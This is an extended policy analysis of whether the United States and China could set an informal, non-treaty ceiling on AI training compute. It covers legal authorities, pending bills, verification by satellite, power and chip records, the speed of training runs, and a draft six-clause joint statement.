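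The act covers exports, though, and training is not an export. A company could train a model in Texas, keep the weights there and let only Americans use it without exporting anything. That would be costly for the leading companies, which have overseas customers and foreign employees. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States. The act would therefore let the government strongly discourage companies from exceeding a ceiling, but not forbid it. The June order also dealt with finished models, and by the time a model is finished, any breach of a training limit has already happened.

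Emergency powers fit less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions during a declared emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property involved. The act therefore fits poorly when an American company trains on its own chips, though it would fit better if the company had large foreign investors. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that relied on another law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to get things made. A president could use a reporting rule under it to learn whether companies had stayed below a ceiling, but the rule would not oblige them to do so.

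A president who claimed the power to stop AI training without a statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. A president who stopped a lawful training run to keep a non-binding promise to China would have a weaker case than Truman, who was trying to keep steel supplied for a war.

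The federal government could also limit its purchases of AI services to companies that stay below the ceiling. The president has wide but limited discretion over procurement. In 2021 and 2022 federal courts blocked an order that required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they found that it probably exceeded the president's power to run procurement economically. A ceiling on training has an even looser connection with the price or quality of what the government buys than the vaccine requirement did. A company could also give up federal work to exceed the ceiling, and the agencies that lost it as a supplier might be the ones that most wanted its best model.

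The remaining option is for a president to seek a written undertaking from each of the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace of development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. A public undertaking would have a little legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose false promises mislead consumers.

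Under antitrust law, companies that agreed with one another to limit training could be accused of conspiring to restrict output. Separate promises to the government would carry less legal risk. So would an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Neither approach would bind a company that declined to sign or one founded later.

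The most workable arrangement under present law is probably separate commitments by each company, backed by the threat of export controls. Something similar already exists for the release of models. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concluded that, combined with the export controls, it amounted to licensing in practice. Beijing might reasonably doubt a ceiling that rested on this arrangement, since a company could challenge it in court and the next president could drop it alone.

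### Bills before Congress

An act of Congress would remove most of these doubts. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main power | Weakness as a basis for a compute ceiling |
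|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes after training |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

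The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a president would need. Evaluators inside the companies could see a training run under way, and the government could order developers to slow down. But its limits would apply to capabilities, which are much harder than FLOP for another country to check. The draft had one Republican backer. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty would let each company decide how much compute was reasonable.

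Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and other systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would give a president ample power to keep a promise to China, but it would stop American developers regardless of what China did.

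None of these measures is law, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. A law meant to support a foreign commitment would also need a clause suspending the American ceiling if the other side exceeded it. None of the measures is known to contain one. Norman Dicks and Dale Bumpers wrote conditions of that kind into their SALT II amendments in 1987. A statute with such a clause would need only ordinary majorities and the president's signature, though ending debate in the Senate would usually take 60 votes, seven fewer than a treaty needs. The same act could approve an agreement with China and give the government power over the companies.

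### China's powers

China's leaders would face fewer domestic obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the Communist Party leadership. China's published rules have a gap similar to America's. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt unreleased research. But officials can stop a private company without a specific statute. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin.

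A Chinese promise would be easier to carry out than an American one, but harder for foreigners to judge. An American ceiling would leave a trail of rules, contracts and lawsuits, while Beijing could issue and withdraw an order privately. China's central government may find provincial officials and military laboratories harder to control than large companies.

China might not want the deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. An equal ceiling would partly answer China's objection because it would bind the leader first, but the side with better training methods would get more from the same number of operations.

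### The record of existing promises

Governments and companies have made many non-binding commitments on AI, but none limits compute. In the best-known one between Washington and Beijing, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues describe this as an agreement "restricting AI control over nuclear weapons systems", which is broader than what the leaders affirmed, since they did not mention uses of AI such as early warning or choosing targets.

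There is no public evidence that either country has broken the commitment, but the two governments arranged no inspections or exchanges of information that would be likely to reveal a breach. The commitment also required nothing new of the United States, which had announced the same policy in 2022. Washington's next proposal was also modest. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had suggested that the two countries warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

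There is better evidence of cooperation on testing. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let government institutes examine their models before release, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. Scholefield and colleagues say this proves that governments can run outside audits and share the results.

Company promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. The average score was just over half the available points, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, so the scores reflect openness as well as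 conduct.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closest to a promise to limit training. At a summit there, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

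Four more companies joined later. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so about two fifths of the 20 had missed the deadline. None of the 12 was Chinese. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but they can't easily tell whether it would abandon a model, because each company sets its own threshold and mostly judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

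In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Like the American pledges on SALT, OpenAI's commitment to those requirements now depended on a rival's conduct, which OpenAI itself would judge.

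## Would an informal compute limit hold?

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any ceiling for training compute, so the case for setting one by political commitment is a set of predictions. It has five premises:

1. A treaty would fail in the Senate or come too late to matter.
2. American and Chinese leaders could agree on a limit without one.
3. Each government could see whether the other was keeping to the limit.
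4. The limit would survive accusations of cheating and changes of government.
5. It would help a later treaty, or at least not take its place.

The argument is weakest on what each government could see.

### A treaty would fail or come too late

A compute treaty would start far short of 67 votes, since only 17 senators signed September's letter asking for an AI agreement with China. Delay may be the bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a ceiling becomes outdated while diplomats negotiate it. The START talks took nine years from opening to signature, and in that time the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3⁹, or about 20,000. New START took only 22 months from the presidents' decision to negotiate to its entry into force, but the compute needed would still fall by a factor of about seven.

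Developing inspection technology would add to the delay. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or control AI computing and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

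The difficulty with this premise is that whatever would block a treaty might also block a promise. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and a president unwilling to seek a treaty is unlikely to press the country's leading AI companies to accept a ceiling by other means. A promise is also not the only alternative to a treaty, because Congress could approve an agreement by ordinary law. The premise is a good reason to make a promise while a binding agreement is being negotiated, but not to give up on that agreement.

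### Leaders could agree without one

Trump and Xi have already made several informal agreements on AI. In May 2026 they agreed to start an official dialogue, and in September they announced regular exchanges on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both, and they match almost word for word. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Vance and his Soviet counterparts also issued separate statements in much the same way in 1977.

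The leaders went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

None of this limits what either country is building. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the November understanding would work. When Bessent announced it in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against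 "dangerous" Chinese models. A compute ceiling low enough to matter would hold back those laboratories first, because they are ahead.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has a more general objection. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants almost the opposite, and in October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A two-country ceiling might suit both, but Kratsios would want it to stay bilateral and Wang would presumably want other countries to join.

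An informal compute limit would also have no negotiated text to rely on. Only researchers' drafts exist, and their proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Carter and Brezhnev could make their 1980 promises in a few sentences because negotiators had spent nearly seven years writing the treaty those promises referred to. The ceilings that governments have observed without a treaty in force came from negotiated texts with definitions and counting rules, except for the withdrawals of 1991, whose results outsiders still cannot confirm. Two presidents could agree on a compute limit quickly, but their officials would still have to settle what counted toward it.

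### What each side could see

Without inspectors, a government would have to rely on satellites, electricity data, sales records and leaks. Koopmanschap and Barten have estimated how much these methods can detect.

Large data centres are easier to spot by satellite than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, but its building can be as small as about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so that much cooling equipment on a small building stands out. In one test, a classifier recognized every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

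Electricity use is less informative. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power in the same way. Foreign governments would also need the utility's records, which China is unlikely to hand over.

Chip sales put an upper limit on how much compute a country could hide. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to trace because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Being able to trace chips helps the United States more than China, since American firms design most of them and the US government licenses their export to China. It will help less as China makes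 more of its own chips, which Bessent says China is trying to do.

A deliberately hidden site could be harder to detect than these figures imply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Visible data centres are the worse problem, because a ceiling on training compute restricts what the chips do, and their owners could be using them to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Ansari finds that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often such methods raise false alarms. Software that reads a cluster's power, network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in settings where the operator cooperated. The accuracy falls when a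 developer splits a run among several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would at first need inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

Satellites could count SALT II's silos directly. A data centre is more like a missile under New START, which satellites can count without seeing how many warheads are on it. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting something visible. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap processing speed as well as total operations, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other at 10²⁰. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach the lower speed, and is also about the smallest that satellites reliably find. But a cap at that level would close or break up most large data centres, including those that only run finished models for customers.

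The best reply is that big training runs are hard to keep secret for other reasons. They involve many people, some of whom change jobs or talk to journalists, and a company usually wants to sell the result, which lets outsiders test it. This is probably true of American companies, but press reports and outside testing would not reveal a model that a Chinese military laboratory trained for its own use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine an agreement made when the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, in which most of the monitoring falls on Americans. An informal limit might produce a similar imbalance without anyone intending it, because China could learn a good deal about American training from the press.

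### How quickly a run could pass the ceiling

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 35 per cent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 3 days, 10²⁶ in about 33 days and 10²⁷ in about 11 months. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips.

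| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000,000 | 48 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |

Different assumptions would change these figures but not the general picture. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent efficiency in their cost estimates, which would cut 33 days to 23. Newer chips are faster than the H100, and a developer that split a run among ten sites of 10,000 chips each could approach the speed of one site with 100,000, depending on how much time it lost moving data between sites.

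Submarines take years to build. The US Navy ordered the Alaska in 1978, laid its keel in 1983 and began sea trials in September 1985. Both governments could see well in advance roughly when the US would risk exceeding the SALT II ceiling, so Reagan's advisers had time to argue about which old submarine to retire. A developer with 100,000 chips already installed could decide to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations and do so before officials had agreed on what to ask.

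Treaty notice periods suit weapons that are slow to build. START I required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START three. Finke recommends four months for a compute limit, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements that one study examined. That period is meant for a party that still has to build its data centres, though the fastest planned gigawatt data centre (roughly a million H100s) will take 12 months. A party that already owned the chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about one month.

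So a government has to give notice before a run passes the ceiling, and that requirement restrains only a government that means to withdraw openly. To guard against the others, the two sides would need an earlier warning. Each could report any run that reached a tenth of the ceiling. With 100,000 chips and a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, the report would come on the fourth day and leave about 30 days for questions before the run reached the ceiling. With a million chips, it would come after eight hours and leave three days.

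A high compute limit is easier to verify than a low one, which is a problem for those who want a strict limit. A site too small for satellites to find could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need nine years to exceed 10²⁷. A site that could exceed 10²⁷ within a month or two would draw about a gigawatt of power and be too large to build unseen.

A developer also could not easily undo a breach. The United States could have gone back under SALT II's ceiling of 1,320 by retiring submarines. A developer that exceeded a compute limit would have a trained model, and deleting one copy would not prove that no others existed. Reagan called the SS-25 violation irreversible for a similar reason.

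### Accusations and elections

The arms record suggests that informal limits can outlast the people who promise them. The 150-kiloton test limit lasted under four American presidents, although one administration spent years accusing Moscow of breaking it. Reagan campaigned against SALT II and then kept within its ceilings for most of his presidency. Four Soviet leaders kept to the treaty's ceilings on missiles with MIRVs.

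The record of American and Chinese cooperation on AI is much worse. The two governments held their first official AI dialogue on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, it produced no major agreement. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that more than two years then passed without another. Meanwhile, Trump dropped Biden's rules on reporting large training runs and exporting model weights. Xi has been in power throughout, so a Chinese official might reasonably see a change of government as a risk mainly on the American side.

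Informal limits also lasted longest when they required little sacrifice. Neither side's armed forces badly wanted tests much above 150 kilotons after 1976, and the SALT II ceilings began to constrain American forces only in 1985, a year before Reagan dropped them. Demand for compute grows much faster than a navy does. A ceiling that constrained no company when the leaders announced it might constrain several a year later, and those companies would have lawyers and allies in Congress to help them fight it.

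Accusations would be harder to resolve than they were over nuclear tests. Seismologists could go back to old recordings, whereas a training run leaves almost no trace outside the building. But Ansari notes that cloud companies already log chip types, chip-hours and network use for billing. These logs don't cover companies that train on their own chips. If each government made its developers keep such records for several years, investigators could later use them to check accusations. A dishonest government could forge the records, but they would have to match its chip purchases and electricity bills.

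### A bridge or a substitute

Supporters of an informal limit usually present it as a first step. Finke says a fixed-term limit could be a stopgap while governments work out better conditions for relaxing it, and Scher and colleagues describe a staged process that begins with a declaration. The 150-kiloton limit eventually became law, and the SALT II years gave both governments some shared ways of counting weapons.

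But an informal limit can also remove the urgency of a treaty. No reductions treaty came while Reagan's pledge lasted, and the test limit went unratified for more than 14 years. An administration that shares Kratsios's dislike of global governance might value a compute pledge as something to offer senators and allies instead of a treaty.

Whether an informal pledge helps or hinders a later treaty probably depends on whether it produces anything the treaty would need. The years of informal SALT II observance produced no updated totals, so they did little to settle the arguments over numbers. A compute pledge that included lists of large data centres and reports of large runs would give negotiators data to check and some experience of checking it. A pledge that only set a numerical limit would give them neither, and the limit would be out of date by the time they negotiated.

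### Whether a cap that nobody can enforce is worse than none

Some critics would argue that a cap without inspections restrains honest governments and helps dishonest ones, so having no cap would be better. Scher and colleagues come close to this view when they write that parties who distrust each other must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", and that if only cautious developers stop, others will carry on. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

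Either side could drop an informal limit if the other cheated, which reduces the risk of agreeing to one but doesn't remove it. As a rough example, suppose China secretly trained a model above the ceiling with 100,000 chips, American intelligence found out three months after the run ended, and an American company then needed 33 days for an equivalent run at 10²⁶ operations. The company would finish about four months after the Chinese one. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so the United States could probably absorb the delay. China, already behind, would suffer more from American cheating. On these figures, the cap isn't obviously worse for Washington than having none, because without one China could make the same run openly.

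The reply is weaker if a single training run could bring decisive power. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems able to do AI research might produce far more capable successors within months, in which case four months would be too long. But that would make an unlimited race dangerous too. The danger calls for inspections, but it doesn't show that an honest government should train such a model itself.

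A stronger objection is that an unverified cap gives governments a reason to hide chips, and hidden chips would be the hardest problem for a later treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to find any chips that governments had concealed during an informal period. A cap could avoid much of this problem by limiting training runs and letting governments own any number of chips, provided that they declared sites above 10 megawatts, which satellites can find anyway.

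A low informal ceiling would probably be worse than none, since a government could break it at a site nobody could find, leaving the side that complied at a real disadvantage. A high ceiling would do little harm and might do some good.

### A minimal pair of statements

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they wanted to promise to limit compute, each could publish a short policy statement containing the same six clauses. The table gives an illustrative version and lists the failure from 1982–1986 that each clause is meant to prevent.

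| Clause | What each government would announce | What went wrong in 1982–1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | No developer under its control will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, counting all sites and all later training | The promise not to undercut SALT II set no number, so Americans measured the Soviet total against 2,250, 2,400 or 2,504 |
| Start date | 1 March 2027, for any run that passes the number after that day, whenever it began | Most SALT II deadlines counted from an entry into force that never came |
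| End date | 1 March 2028, unless both governments publish a renewal | Reagan's pledge had no end date, and the treaty's expiry became an argument for dropping it |
| Consultation channel | The September 2026 incident channel handles reports of runs above 10²⁶ and questions about suspected breaches, with an answer and chip records due in 14 days | Washington complained for years in the joint commission without getting an explanation it accepted |
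| Raising the number | Only when both publish the same new number on the same day | Nobody could amend the limit of one new missile type, so Moscow deployed the SS-25 under a disputed label |
| Grounds for ending early | An unexplained run above the number, by the other side or in a third country, and four months' notice before passing the number | Reagan tied observance to the Soviet build-up and to Soviet bargaining in Geneva, and Washington alone judged both |

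The ceiling is set as high as 10²⁷ because only a very large site could pass it quickly, and outsiders can see a site that large. The number also has some support among researchers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, four set a ceiling on training compute, and two of those set it at 10²⁷. The ceiling might restrict nobody at first, as SALT II's total restricted few American forces in 1980. The parties could later lower it by the same procedure they would use to raise it.

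The term is only one year because a fixed limit quickly becomes less restrictive as training grows more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, after five years under the same ceiling developers could train models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. But Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will spend the time preparing to exceed it, so they might have a training run ready for 2 March 2028. The governments could reduce that risk by deciding on renewal several months before that date. Third countries are another reason for a short term. Scher and colleagues think that an American and Chinese limit without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

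The two texts could differ in style, but differences in substance would be risky. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that they meant different things by "stability". Statements on AI could differ even in what they call the technology. If the American statement limited "super intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI", a company might claim that its model was one and not the other. Both statements should refer to any model trained on data, whatever its developer calls it.

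The consultation clause needs technical staff as well as a telephone line. According to Fudan University, trade negotiators were handling most AI questions between the two governments as of May 2026, mainly because they already met often. They could pass on a complaint quickly, but few could judge a chip log. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that without agencies able to define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' backing "produces a channel rather than a process". Each statement could name a technical office that would answer questions within the 14 days.

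China would probably object to the narrow grounds for ending the limit. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and China might want the right to stop observing the ceiling if the controls became tighter still, much as Putin tied New START's numbers to American missile defences. If the statements allowed that, each side could again blame the other for conduct that the ceiling did not cover, but without that right China might refuse to issue a statement.

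The clauses also could not make a government want to observe them. In November 1986 Reagan's advisers rejected a cheap way of staying under the SALT II limit, partly because it would have looked like a retreat. An end date would have helped a little, because a president who had changed his mind could have let the promise lapse on a day Moscow already expected, without deploying a bomber to show that he was free of it.
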